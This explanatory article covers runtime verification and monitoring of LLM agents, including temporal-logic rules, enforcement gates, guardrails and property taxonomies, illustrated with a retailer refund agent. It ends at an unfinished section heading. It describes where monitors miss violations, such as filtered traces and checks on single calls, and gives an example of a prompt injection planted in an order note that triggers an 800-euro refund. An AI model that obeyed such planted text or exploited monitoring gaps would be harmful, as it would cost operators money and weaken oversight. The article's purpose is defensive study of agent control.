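# Runtime specification and monitoring of properties for deployed AI agents

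## What does it mean to specify and monitor an agent while it runs?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by choosing and making tool calls. A tool call is a request to run a function with given arguments, for example to look up an order, send an email or refund 80 euros. Agents are now used in software engineering, healthcare and customer service, and some of their actions are hard or impossible to reverse. Their operators therefore want them to follow rules about which actions they may take, in what order and at what cost. Runtime monitoring means using a program to check an agent's behaviour against these rules while it runs. The approach and most of its vocabulary come from runtime verification, a branch of computer science first developed for ordinary software.

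### From the agent loop to a trace

A language model only produces output. When it requests a tool call, the software around it runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again, repeating this until the model answers in text alone. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) places its checks at the tool calls because the model's reasoning can affect the outside world only through them.

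The loop produces a record with almost no extra work. Anthropic's agent software, for instance, emits a message for each piece of text or tool call from the model, and another containing the result after each tool execution. A run's trace is the ordered record of its messages, tool calls, results and handovers to other agents.

Consider a retailer's customer-service agent that looks up orders, issues refunds, sends email and hands cases to a billing agent. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. One run might leave this trace:

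1. **Request.** The customer asks for the money back.
2. **Customer lookup.** The agent finds the customer's account.
3. **Order lookup.** The result shows an order of 80 euros, paid by card.
4. **Handover.** The agent passes the case to the billing agent.
5. **Refund.** The billing agent returns 80 euros to the card.
6. **Email.** A message confirming the refund goes to the customer.

Each entry combines a call with its result. Xiao and colleagues make a similar design choice. They keep the full history of events but derive a shorter trace from it, with one position per agent action, and a tool's result fills a field of the call that produced it. The field stays empty until the tool returns, so a check that must run before the refund cannot use the refund's result. They also store facts that persist across events, such as the caller's identity, and running counts, such as tokens consumed.

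A monitor can check only what the trace records. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (Ferrando, 2026) demonstrates this with an agent that handles security incidents and may send a report on an incident only after approval for that same incident. A scripted test contained eight reporting requests, six of them unsafe. With the full record, the checks stopped all six and let the two legitimate reports through. When Ferrando removed the incident identifiers from one monitor's view, an approval for incident A let through a report on incident B. When that monitor received only the events from one of the two software interfaces, it missed the approvals and blocked both legitimate reports. This test of eight scripted requests doesn't measure error rates in practice, but the same problem applies to other agents. For example, if a retailer's trace records "customer lookup" without identifying the customer,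 a monitor can't enforce a rule that depends on which customer was looked up.

The source of a trace entry also matters. If the model writes "I have verified this customer", that sentence is an event in the trace, but it is not evidence that a lookup took place.

### Properties, specifications and verdicts

A property is a condition that a trace either meets or breaks. *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, by Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, defines a property mathematically as the set of acceptable traces, and a specification as text that picks out that set. Several specifications can describe the same property. English is poorly suited to writing specifications because a sentence such as "identify the customer before refunding" doesn't pick out a definite set. It leaves open whether an email address typed into the chat identifies the customer, and whether yesterday's lookup counts. An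 agent's specification is therefore a property written precisely enough for a program to check, often as a formula in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order and timing of events.

The monitor is the program that does the checking. *A Brief Account of Runtime Verification* (Leucker and Schallhart, 2008) defines it as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict". While the agent is running, that finite trace is only the beginning of the run, so the monitor needs three verdicts: met, broken and not yet decided. If the rule is that no refund may ever exceed 100 euros and none has so far, the verdict is "not yet decided", because the next event could break the rule.

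Leucker and Schallhart require that a monitor not report a property as met or broken while some continuation of the trace could still lead to the opposite verdict. They also require the monitor to report a verdict as soon as every continuation leads to it.

The trace above illustrates both demands. Under the rule "never refund before identifying the customer", with event 2 as the identification and one customer per run, the verdict is undecided after the request. The customer lookup settles it as met, because any refund must now come after the lookup. Without event 2, the verdict stays undecided through the order lookup and the handover, then becomes broken at the refund. The trace shows that the refund broke the rule, and a later lookup does not change the verdict.

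By contrast, no finite trace can show that "every request is eventually answered" has been broken. The request open after event 1 may stay open for an hour or a week, but the answer could always be the next event. The email at event 6 doesn't show that the rule holds either, because the customer may write again and never hear back. Leucker and Schallhart use this request-and-acknowledgement pattern as their example of a property on which a three-verdict monitor never reaches a decision.

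### Safety and liveness

The difference between the two rules is an old one. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, separated statements that "something will not happen", which he called safety properties, from statements that "something must happen", which he called liveness properties. Lamport needed the distinction because the two kinds call for different methods of proof. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, then made it exact, for executions treated as infinite sequences:

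- *P* is a **safety property** if every execution that breaks *P* has a finite beginning after which no continuation whatever can satisfy *P*.
- *P* is a **liveness property** if every finite beginning, however bad it looks, has some continuation that satisfies *P*.

Under the first definition, a violation always happens at an identifiable point, such as the refund in the shortened trace. Under the second, any finite trace can still be continued in a way that satisfies the property. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is the guarantee that every request for service is eventually satisfied.

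They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Many rules that people write down combine the two. For example, "The agent identifies the customer, and issues no refund until it has done so" prohibits a refund before identification and also requires that the identification eventually happen. A monitor can identify the event that breaks the prohibition, but no event shows that the requirement has been broken, because the agent could still identify the customer later.

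Monitors are useful for more than safety properties, and Leucker and Schallhart call the opposite belief misleading. "The agent eventually sends a confirmation email" is a liveness property. A monitor can report it as met at event 6, but can never report it as broken. For rules that stay undecided forever, Leucker and Schallhart describe a finer scale that splits "not yet decided" into *presumably met*, when no request is open, and *presumably broken*, when one is.

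A more practical solution also exists, because agent sessions end. Xiao and colleagues keep an obligation pending during the session and count it as a failure if the session closes without the required response. The retailer can then find out whether customers were neglected, but too late to block anything. A deadline helps more because the rule then breaks at a definite moment. "Every request gets an answer within 24 hours" is therefore a safety property, provided the monitor has a clock.

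Whether a property is a *safety* property in this sense depends on its logical form, not on whether violating it causes harm. "Never send two emails in a row" is a safety property even if a second email would harm nobody, while "every report of a dangerous product eventually reaches a human" is a liveness property, though lives may depend on it. A rule meant to prevent harm to users, the operator or others is a *safety requirement*, whatever its logical form.

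### Observing a call and holding it

Leucker and Schallhart limit runtime verification to detecting that a run has met or broken a property, and treat any reaction as a further step. Acting on the verdict, for instance by blocking a call before it takes effect, is enforcement. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, makes the same distinction and treats specification, verification and enforcement as separate problems, each with its own failure modes.

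Whether a monitor can enforce a property depends on how it connects to the agent. Bartocci and colleagues describe a range of arrangements. An offline monitor checks a stored trace after the run ends. An online monitor can run asynchronously, reading events as they arrive while the system continues, which delays the system less but may report violations late. It can also run in lock-step, where the system waits after each event until the monitor has processed it.

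For agents, Ferrando makes this more precise by distinguishing two kinds of event. An observation event reports that something is happening or has happened. A decision event comes before an operation and holds it until the monitors return their verdicts, so only a decision event allows a monitor to prevent the operation. If the retailer's monitor detects the refund in a log, it can alert a colleague or start recovering the money, but the 80 euros have already gone out. The wait can be short. In Ferrando's timing tests, the first monitor at a held tool call added about 0.28 milliseconds, but this was a dummy monitor that answered immediately. A check that has to call another language model would take far longer.

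Holding calls creates a problem that observation alone doesn't. Suppose the agent attempts a refund before the customer lookup and the system blocks it. The agent then does the lookup and tries again. The second attempt is proper, but a monitor that tracks attempts has already returned a final verdict of "broken". If the system blocks whenever the verdict is "broken", it will block this refund and every later one. Ferrando's solution is a gate that checks whether the *current* request is allowed, given what has actually taken effect so far, and a separate audit record that keeps the failed attempt. Resetting the monitor after each block won't work, because the reset could erase an approval, or the withdrawal of one, that later checks depend on. A gate can prevent violations only if every refund has to pass through it, which is one of several conditions that limit enforcement.

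### Where guardrails fit

Agent developers mostly talk about guardrails, which are checks around the model that can block, change or escalate an input, output or action. A guardrail enforces a decision that may come from a monitor that reads the whole trace, a fixed test on a single call, or a judge. A judge is a model that scores whether an action or text breaks a rule, and it can be wrong.

The rule determines how much of the trace the check needs. "No refund above 100 euros" requires only the call at event 5. "No refund above the order total" also requires event 3, and the identification rule requires event 2. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes the defences shipped with tool-using agents as mostly rules applied to one call or one prompt at a time. Its evidence is a handful of published systems and benchmark defences, not a survey of deployments. If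 the pattern holds more widely, many guardrails would accept the shortened trace, because 80 euros is a small refund and the call is well formed.

Commercial products do have places to attach a stricter check. Anthropic's *Intercept and control agent behavior with hooks* describes how developers can run their own code whenever the agent calls a tool, to log the call, block it before it executes or require human approval. OpenAI's agent software similarly pauses a run until a person approves or rejects a sensitive call. It also offers two modes for guardrails on the incoming request, which match the older distinction between synchronous and asynchronous monitoring. In blocking mode, the agent doesn't start until the check has finished. In parallel mode, both start together, which saves time, but the agent may already have made a tool call when the check fails. OpenAI recommends blocking mode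 where the cost or risk of starting the agent is too high, which seems to be the case for an agent that can pay out money.

### Where the method comes from, and why testing is not enough

In 1977, Lamport wanted to prove concurrent programs correct before anyone ran them, because their processes can interleave in too many ways to test. That same year, Amir Pnueli proposed temporal logic for stating what such programs should do over time. Model checking grew out of this work, and uses a program to determine whether *all* runs of a system's model satisfy a temporal formula.

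Runtime verification uses the same formulas but doesn't need a model of the system. It checks whether the one run in progress satisfies the formula, which is much easier to compute and works even when nobody can inspect the system's internals. Researchers had monitored programs long before, but the field under its present name formed around a workshop in 2001, according to Bartocci and colleagues. The automatic construction of monitors is central to the theory. In *Runtime verification for LTL and TLTL*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart set out the three verdicts for temporal formulas and a procedure that generates a monitor from a formula. The monitor is a finite-state machine that moves between states as events arrive, and each state carries a verdict.

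Runtime verification suits agents rather well. In 2008, Leucker and Schallhart recommended it for systems whose behaviour depends heavily on an environment that nobody can describe precisely in advance. An agent's main component, the language model, is also hard to describe. In *Watchdogs and Oracles*, Ferrando (2025) argues that formal verification before deployment is impractical because language models are stochastic, their internal reasoning is opaque, and their makers keep updating them. He bases this on the nature of the models and offers no measurements, but the argument is hard to dispute for the retailer. The model chooses each action and its arguments at run time, partly in response to whatever customers type. Even if it looked up the customer first in a hundred test conversations, it might not do so in the next one, and the test results may no longer apply after a model update.

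Tests that check only outcomes also miss skipped steps. *AgentLTL* (2026) contrasts two runs that give the same correct answer, one of which skipped the retrieval calls that should have supported it. A test of the answer passes both. In the retailer's case, such a test would pass a refund that went to the right person even though the agent never checked who was asking.

Testing before release is still useful because it can find faults before a customer does, and testing and monitoring can share the same rules. Xiao and colleagues use one set of specifications both to hold calls in live sessions and to score recorded traces. Leucker and Schallhart describe monitoring in the finished system as "testing forever". Monitoring also shares a limit with testing, since it covers only the runs that take place. A year without a detected violation does not prove that the next run will comply.

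## Which properties are specified, and how are they sorted into kinds?

The rules that an operator sets for an agent mostly concern behaviour (which actions it takes and in what order), resource use, safety (what harm it must not cause) and coordination with other agents. Researchers have not agreed on a single classification, and the best one depends on what it is used for. Some sort properties by logical form, others by the data that a check has to read, or by the cause and effect of a failure.

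### Four practical categories

The broken-kettle case, with its refund of 80 euros, can illustrate all four.

Behaviour properties restrict actions and their order. One example, which the trace meets, is "No refund before the order lookup has returned". *VIGIL* (2026), which presents a system for enforcing the written instructions that come with an agent's skills, describes three typical patterns: an action that requires a particular check first, a duty the agent must fulfil before releasing a document, and a data flow that must never occur.

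Resource properties limit an agent's use of tokens, tool calls, money or time. The retailer might allow 20 tool calls and 50,000 tokens per case. The kettle case stays far below 20 calls, but a monitor can check the token limit only if the trace records token counts. *Agent Contracts* (2026), which proposes a formal way to set such limits, compared eight major agent frameworks and found that none had an equivalent layer of cost budgets and deadlines.

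Safety, as a practical category, covers rules meant to prevent harm to customers, the retailer or anyone else, such as "no email contains another customer's personal data". To check this rule at event 6, the monitor has to know both the recipient's address and whose data the email contains.

Coordination properties govern how agents hand over work, wait for each other and share information. One for the retailer is "After a handover, only the billing agent issues refunds on the case, and the customer-service agent confirms a refund only once the billing agent has reported it." Without this rule, both agents might refund the kettle while following their own instructions, and the customer would receive 160 euros in total. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) gives a related example, that an agent should never hold two conflicting commitments at once. Promising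 both a refund and a replacement for the same kettle would break that rule. According to *A Trace-Based Assurance Framework for Agentic AI Orchestration* (2026), frameworks such as AutoGen and LangGraph make multi-agent systems easier to build and debug, but typically don't enforce properties such as termination (every run ends) or role stability (each agent keeps to its role).

Failures of behaviour and coordination can appear together. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) applied temporal-logic checks to a system of three agents. With large, capable models, the system passed every check across many runs. When the researchers put smaller models into two of the agents, the checks detected both out-of-order tool calls and failed handovers between agents. The test covered only one system and used 2025 models, so it is weak evidence of how often current agents fail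 in either way.

The categories also overlap. A cap on refunds limits spending and helps prevent fraud, but the two purposes require different totals. As a spending limit, the cap might allow 500 euros of refunds a day across all customers. Refunding seven customers 80 euros each for broken kettles would exceed it without any fraud. Three 80-euro refunds to one customer who bought a single kettle would stay well within it, although at least two are wrong. To catch those, the monitor needs a total for each customer or order. The two cases also need different responses, because a manager can raise a daily budget that has run out, but the repeated refunds should wait until someone has looked into them.

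*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026), a review of 262 papers on validating agents, uses a similar list of headings: behavioural, safety, temporal, regulatory and multi-agent. It places 105 papers mainly under behaviour and only 14 under the temporal heading. "Temporal" here refers to whether an agent remains acceptable over long periods as its memory, model and surroundings change, not to the order of events in one run. Resource use has no heading of its own. Mirto and colleagues call the headings heuristic and overlapping, and their figures count papers, not the rules that operators write.

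### Two meanings of "safety"

The practical category of safety is easy to confuse with safety properties in verification, which are defined by their logical form rather than by harm. One of Alpern and Schneider's examples is first-come-first-served, which a system violates by serving a request out of turn. "Answer customers in the order they wrote" is therefore a safety property, even though breaking it injures nobody.

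A safety requirement can also have the form of a liveness property. Suppose the agent has emailed a customer's address and order history to a stranger. "The customer eventually learns of the leak" is a liveness property, but it serves safety because it lets the customer take precautions.

People confuse the two meanings of "safety" largely because they often coincide. Protective rules are usually written as prohibitions, and a prohibition on a definite event is a safety property in the formal sense. The three patterns in *VIGIL* are all safety properties in this sense, although the first two mainly concern the order of actions.

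Dantas and colleagues use the term even more loosely, defining a "plan safety property" as any temporal-logic formula over an agent's actions and states. "The agent eventually sends a confirmation email" would qualify, even though it is a liveness property in the older vocabulary and has little to do with harm. The definition suits their purpose because they consider finite plans, and it is clear by the end of a plan whether it included the email. But readers can't compare claims about "safety properties" across papers without checking which definition each paper uses. For instance, a proof that a monitor enforces every safety property is about the form of the rules, and doesn't establish that anyone has written the rules needed to protect customers.

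The formal classes also overlap less than the practical categories do. Alpern and Schneider showed that only one property, the trivial one that every execution satisfies, is both a safety and a liveness property. Many properties are neither. By contrast, a refund cap belongs to two practical categories.

### A catalogue of thirty properties

*Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) gives the most detailed formal list of properties. It models a host agent, which receives the user's request, divides it into sub-tasks and gives these to other agents and tools. It also models a task lifecycle, the states each sub-task passes through, such as "ready", "in progress", "failed" and "completed". Both models draw on the Model Context Protocol, which connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent, which connects agents to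 each other.

The catalogue contains 16 properties for the host agent and 14 for the task lifecycle. The abstract mentions four headings, but the full lists use six:

| Heading | Host agent | Task lifecycle | Example | Logical form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liveness | 6 | 6 | Every user prompt eventually gets a response | Liveness |
| Safety | 5 | 5 | A sub-task starts only after those it depends on are complete | Safety |
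| Completeness | 1 | 0 | Every prompt eventually leads to a plan or a clarification | Liveness |
| Fairness | 2 | 0 | Every call to another agent eventually gets a response | Liveness |
| Reachability | 2 | 0 | The host agent can reach a state in which it replies | About possible runs |
| Transition constraints | 0 | 3 | A failed sub-task with no fallback moves next to retry, error or cancelled | Safety |

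The last column classifies the published formulas by Alpern and Schneider's definitions. The properties under the six headings become 15 liveness properties, 13 safety properties and two statements about reachability. The formula for answering prompts is AG(*request* → AF *response*), where AG means "at every point of every possible run" and AF means "on every continuation, eventually". The fairness formula has the same form, with a call to another agent in place of the user's request. A separate fairness heading is still useful to an engineer, because fairness concerns outside services the host agent depends on, whereas most of the liveness properties concern the host agent's own progress.

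Allegrini and colleagues list one property under completeness, which they describe as a guarantee that the system will find a valid solution if one exists. The property is weaker than that guarantee. It requires only that each prompt lead to a plan or a clarification, so a bad plan would satisfy it.

Reachability is different because it concerns what could happen. The formula EF *response* means that at least one possible run leads to a response. A monitor that sees one run end without a response can't rule out that another run would have produced one. Such a property has to be verified by model checking instead, which the retailer could use before deployment to make sure that its workflow contains a path from a complaint to a human employee.

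A monitor therefore cannot report violations of half the properties in the catalogue until somebody adds a deadline or the session ends. The catalogue covers behaviour and coordination thoroughly, but it lacks properties that the retailer would want, such as limits on tokens or money and rules about what an email says. One safety property allows the host agent to call only agents and tools that have passed validation, and Allegrini and colleagues assume that the validation module works correctly. Designers can check the catalogue's requirements against a model, but the catalogue doesn't measure how often real agents break them.

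### What the agent does and why

All of these properties concern actions and states. Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, argues that they are not enough for trusting an agent. Sifakis divides behavioural properties, which depend only on observed inputs and outputs, into safety, security and progress. Cognitive properties depend on what the agent knows and how it reaches decisions. They are either normative, concerning whether decisions conform to laws and other norms, or intent-directed, concerning how the agent chooses and plans its goals.

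Sifakis illustrates the difference with an agent that drives through a red light. The agent may have lacked the traffic rule, or it may have had the rule and put another goal first. Similarly, if the retailer's billing agent refunds a kettle after the return period has expired, the trace shows a broken rule but may not show whether the model misread the dates or gave more weight to ending a complaint. A written explanation from the model wouldn't settle this, since it is only another output.

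A monitor can block the refund without knowing the agent's reason for it. The reason matters more for predicting what the agent will do in untested cases. Sifakis argues that an AI system that passes a human driving test has shown competent behaviour under the test's conditions, but not that it has the knowledge to cope elsewhere. This is a reasonable objection to relying on a record of good behaviour, but it doesn't yet give a monitor anything to check. Sifakis offers informal principles rather than exact definitions of the cognitive properties, and regards their assessment as an open research problem.

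The behavioural side of this scheme separates security properties from safety properties, which the practical category of safety combines. Security properties protect against unauthorised access and malicious interference, while safety properties rule out dangerous states in general. The distinction helps when assigning responsibility inside a company, but it usually doesn't matter for a monitor that stops emails containing card numbers, because a leak does the same damage whether an attacker or a model's mistake caused it.

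Resource use falls on both sides of Sifakis's division between avoiding bad outcomes and making progress. Staying within a resource limit is an "invariant goal", which the agent must respect continuously, just as a car must avoid collisions. Efficiency is a progress property. The retailer's rules divide the same way. An agent violates "at most 50,000 tokens per case" at a definite moment, but "don't waste tokens" is a matter of degree and needs a threshold before a monitor can enforce it.

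### Sorting by what a check must read

Anyone building a monitor needs to know what information it requires. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* sorts policies on this basis, into four classes that apply readily to the retailer:

- **The current call.** "No single refund exceeds 100 euros" needs only the pending call. The paper calls such policies action-local.
- **Earlier data.** "A refund goes only to the card used for the order" requires the result of the order lookup. It depends on provenance, the record of where a value used in an action came from. These policies are relational and history-dependent.
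- **Elapsed time.** "A refund needs an approval from the past 24 hours" requires a clock as well as the history. These are metric and history-dependent.
- **The meaning of text.** "The email doesn't promise compensation" depends on what the message means, however the agent phrases it. The paper calls these policies content-semantic.

The division determines whether a symbolic check is enough. Such a check applies fixed rules to recorded data, with no model judging meaning, and can handle everything except the policies about text. For those, the operator generally needs a judge, which can err, or has to accept a crude substitute such as a list of forbidden words.

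One practical category can include properties from several of these classes. A limit on each refund and a daily limit for each customer are both resource limits, but the first requires only the current call, while the second requires earlier refunds and a clock. A policy that depends on history can also reduce to a check on the current action if the trace omits the earlier events it needs. When the researchers replayed recorded agent runs, their general rules requiring prior approval amounted to checks on the type of action, because the recordings rarely contained approvals.

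Several of the same researchers propose a different division in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026), which splits each clause of a written policy into three parts. The spatial part covers where an action may take effect and where a record may be sent, the temporal part covers order and time limits, and the semantic part covers the content of a text.

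Their main example is a simulated agent that plans medical evacuations. An aircraft flying under the protective medical marking may carry only medical cargo. The agent requests the marking, plans a route across the front line, amends the cargo list and sends the aircraft. The amended list mentions ammunition only in its free text, while the structured field still reads "cargo". Each of the four calls is acceptable on its own. To stop the last one, a monitor needs the aircraft's destination, a record of the marking request and the free text of the cargo list.

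In the retailer's case, the spatial part would cover which systems a customer's record can reach. Suppose the billing agent may share records with the payment provider, and someone then connects the provider's system to a marketing firm. A record could now reach the marketing firm although no rule about the billing agent has changed. Kekatos and colleagues show that no single formula in the temporal logic they use can express this kind of reachability for networks of every size. They concede that this result alone matters little in practice, because a formula can list every path through a small, known network. Their main argument for checking the spatial part separately is that new connections can open during a run, which makes a formula that lists the original paths out of date. But they acknowledge that a formula written for a fixed maximum number of systems can take new connections into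 account, so this argument is weaker for a retailer with a handful of systems.

Kekatos and colleagues tested the split on nine attacks in each of two simulated military settings. Without a monitor, all the attacks succeeded. A monitor that checked all three parts and also blocked suspected violations stopped every attack and blocked none of the harmless runs. When it checked only one or two of the parts, a substantial share of the attacks still succeeded. The tests were small, the scenarios were built around combinations of the parts, and the semantic check was a fixed list of cue words, so the results show that the parts can complement each other but not how often a real policy needs all three. Kekatos and colleagues don't claim that three is the right number. Their framework can't express a requirement that something eventually happen, such as a casualty reaching a surgical facility.

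### Sorting by cause, failure and harm

When something has gone wrong, an operator needs a classification of failures more than one of formulas. *AgentDoG* (2026), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, provides one along three dimensions:

- **Risk source** is where the problem came from. There are eight types in four groups: user input, the agent's observations, outside tools, and the model's own errors.
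- **Failure mode** is how the problem showed in what the agent did or wrote. Six types concern behaviour, among them improper tool use and departures from a set procedure. Five concern output, such as misleading information.
- **Real-world harm** is the damage. The ten types include financial loss, loss of privacy and harm to health.

Suppose a note attached to the kettle order contains a hidden instruction to refund 800 euros, and the billing agent obeys. The source is an indirect prompt injection, an instruction planted in material the agent reads. The failure mode is an over-privileged action, and the harm is financial. Prompt injection can cause unauthorised access, but a flat list of risks would present the two as alternatives. But the dimensions are not always easy to apply. *AgentDoG* itself treats unauthorised access as a harm in its introduction and as a failure in the agent's behaviour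 a page later.

The taxonomy is for labeling recorded runs and training models to diagnose them. For writing rules, the failure mode is usually the most useful dimension, because a monitor can act on it before the damage occurs. The source may not be visible in the trace, and financial harm is certain only once the money is gone. The failure modes include "inefficient or wasteful execution", so a run that uses up its budget counts as a safety failure here, even if the task succeeds. None of the 29 types covers a failure between agents, such as the double refund.

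### The data and the check for each category

Under Ferrando's condition, a monitor's view of the trace contains enough information to check a property exactly when any two traces that look identical to the monitor have the same correct answer. If the answers differ, no monitor with that view can be right about both traces.

Filtering can violate the condition in ways that are easy to miss. For example, if an approval is valid only for the next six events, a monitor that doesn't receive routine diagnostic events undercounts and may accept the approval after it expires.

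One agent often needs several kinds of check. In Ferrando's incident-response example, a temporal monitor handles approvals, and a separate program inspects a report's destination and contents. The table gives the usual starting point for each practical category.

| Category | Data needed | Usual kind of check |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Tool names, arguments and results, in order, and which calls took effect | Symbolic: a temporal-logic formula or a state machine |
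| Resource use | Amounts, token counts and times, with the customer or case to which they belong | Symbolic: a running total or timer compared with a limit |
| Safety | Recipients, amounts and the provenance of values; for some rules, the full text of messages | Symbolic for recorded values; a judge where meaning matters |
| Coordination | Events from every agent involved, with a shared case number, the sender and receiver of each handover, and a reliable order | Symbolic, over the combined trace, often with a deadline for replies |

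## How are rules about actions and their order written and checked?

Some rules concern a single action, such as a refund above a certain amount. Rules about order also depend on earlier events, so they need a language that can refer to those events and a monitor that keeps a record of them.

### Rules on a single action

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, present a small language in which every rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The trigger is the event that activates the rule: an action the agent is about to take, a change in its surroundings, or the end of the task. The check is a list of conditions, all of which must be true for the rule to apply. The enforcement is what the software does in that case. In their main example, an agent that transfers money needs the user's confirmation unless the recipient is a family member. A refund rule for the retailer would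 look much the same:

```
rule @inspect_large_refund
trigger refund
check amount_over_100_euros
enforce user_inspection
end
```

When the billing agent proposes a refund, the software evaluates `amount_over_100_euros`, a short function that the retailer's developers have to write. The refund for the broken kettle is 80 euros, so the function returns false and the call goes ahead. A refund of 800 euros would wait until a person approves it. That person should be an employee, since the customer would presumably approve the refund. The other enforcement options are to stop the task, run a predefined action, or tell the model which rule was broken so that it can plan a different step.

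Wang and colleagues tested the language on three kinds of agent, using rules they mostly wrote by hand from descriptions of the risks. They don't name the language model the agents used.

The code-writing agent received 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, such as posting sensitive files online. It tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them. The researchers, acting as the human inspectors, then let 58 of the flagged programs run because they were harmless. The rules flagged nothing in two categories, where the agent's code didn't contain the requested flaw. Outside those two categories, the rules flagged 91% of the attempts, which is probably the basis for the reported "over 90%".

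For household tasks, the unguarded agent carried out up to 79% of the hazardous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With the rules it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A dozen rules covered 250 hazardous cases. One rule covered 96 of them by stopping the agent from pouring liquid onto anything not on a list of things allowed to get wet. The driving agent faced eight scenarios in which it had previously broken a traffic rule or got stuck. With six rules adapted from earlier work on the same scenarios, it complied in every run.

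Evaluating the conditions took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while an average run lasted 25 seconds for the code agent and 10 for the household agent. However, the rules were written for the risks in the tests. The results show that the language can express such rules and that the software applies them quickly, but not how well rules would work against risks their writers hadn't foreseen.

### What a check on one call misses

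A call can be acceptable in itself and still break a rule, like the refund in the kettle trace without its customer lookup. Xiao and colleagues constructed four violations of this kind, in which every individual call also occurs in some compliant run:

- a refund without an earlier policy check
- a change to a file after a money-laundering check that should have frozen it
- a third transfer when the limit is two
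- a message sent after the agent has read untrusted content, without a fresh confirmation

A guard that checks only the current call cannot detect any of the four violations. The paper's monitor detected all four and raised no alarms on the compliant runs.

AgentSpec can do somewhat better than such a guard because its conditions are ordinary functions that can receive the history of the run. A developer could write one that searches the history for a customer lookup, but the language has no operator for "before", so the order rule would exist only inside that function. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* argues more generally that rule engines can check history with enough custom code, but that each application needs its own code, which is hard to audit or reuse. Temporal logic states the order in the rule itself, and a general-purpose monitor keeps track of the history.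 According to Dantas and colleagues, temporal logic has become the dominant specification language in research on verifying LLM agents.

### Always, once and since

Three operators are enough for many rules about order. Each is true or false at a given position in the trace:

- **Always**, written □*p*, is true if *p* holds now and at every later position.
- **Once in the past**, written ◆*p*, is true if *p* holds now or held at some earlier position.
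- **Since**, written *p* S *q*, is true if *q* held at some position up to now and *p* has held at every position after that one.

With an arrow for "if … then", the rule "no order is read before its owner is identified" becomes

□(*read_order* → ◆*identified*)

For now, assume that each run involves one customer, so that *identified* can only refer to that person. A monitor evaluates the part in brackets at each event of the kettle trace:

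| Event | *read_order* | ◆*identified* | *read_order* → ◆*identified* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Request | false | false | true |
| 2. Customer lookup | false | true | true |
| 3. Order lookup | true | true | true |
| 4. Handover | false | true | true |
| 5. Refund | false | true | true |
| 6. Email | false | true | true |

At event 1 the bracketed formula is true because the agent isn't reading an order. ◆*identified* is true from event 2 onwards, so the rule can no longer be broken. If the agent skips the customer lookup, the formula is false at the order lookup, and a monitor that holds calls can block that lookup before any order data reaches the model.

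The monitor stores a single true-or-false value for ◆*identified*, so it doesn't have to search the trace each time. At each event, the new value is true if the old one was true or if the agent has just identified the customer. "Since" also needs one stored value. The formula *p* S *q* is true now if *q* holds now, or if *p* holds now and the stored value was true. The memory and the work per event therefore stay the same however long the conversation becomes.

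"Since" is useful for permissions that somebody can withdraw. Suppose a manager approves a refund and then changes their mind. The condition ◆*approved* stays true, because the approval did happen. The rule

□(*refund* → (¬*withdrawn* S *approved*))

where ¬ means "not", blocks the refund after the withdrawal and allows it again only after a new approval.

Some languages express the same rules with operators that refer to future events. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses an operator called "weak until". With this operator, the identification rule is written ¬*read_order* W *identified*, which forbids reading an order until the identification occurs, or for the whole run if it never occurs. Ordinary "until" would also require the identification to happen eventually, so a session in which a customer only asked about the shop's opening hours would end in a violation.

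### The right order, within the last day

If a run can involve several customers, the formula above has a gap. The agent could identify Anna and then read Ben's order, and *identified* would be true. First-order temporal logic closes the gap by attaching data to events and adding "for all", written ∀:

□ ∀*o*, *c* (*read_order*(*o*) ∧ *owner*(*o*, *c*) → ◆*identified*(*c*))

In words, the agent must identify customer *c* before it reads any order *o* that belongs to *c*. The monitor now stores the set of customers identified so far instead of one true-or-false value. It also needs the order's owner before the agent reads the order. The trace may not contain this yet, so the monitor may have to get it from the order database.

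Approvals work the same way. Under □ ∀*o* (*refund*(*o*) → ◆*approved*(*o*)), approving a refund for a toaster doesn't permit a refund for the kettle. Anand and colleagues give the example of a travel agent that must check the distance between two cities before booking a flight. A check for Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. A rule that doesn't keep track of the route can also be too strict. If it forbids flights under 500 kilometres, one short route would rule out every flight.

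Metric first-order temporal logic adds time windows to this. The retailer could require an approval from the past 24 hours:

□ ∀*o* (*refund*(*o*) → ◆<sub>≤24h</sub> *approved*(*o*))

The window also saves memory, because the monitor can discard approvals once they are more than a day old.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* tested rules of this kind with MonPoly, an existing monitor for the logic, and with replays of recorded agent runs. One comparison used banking tasks performed by GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The recordings contained no approvals, so a rule requiring approval before every transfer fired in 79% of the successful attacks and 44% of the harmless runs. Narrowing the rule to transfers to payees who had never appeared in the account data available to the agent reduced these figures to 70% and 24%.

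Only 25 of those runs were harmless, so the percentages are uncertain. In the 700 harmless banking runs recorded across all available models, the narrower rule removed 75 false alarms. It could not add any, because it fires only where the general rule does. Matching the data helps, but a rule that fires in a quarter of harmless runs is still a poor basis for automatic blocking.

The recordings had no timestamps either, so the researchers wrote their own logs to test the time windows. Under a rule requiring consent from the past 24 hours, a data export passed with 12-hour-old consent and failed with 48-hour-old consent. The failing case passed once the log included a renewed consent. These tests confirmed that the monitor handles elapsed time, but not that such rules work well in deployment.

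### How Agent-C checks a call

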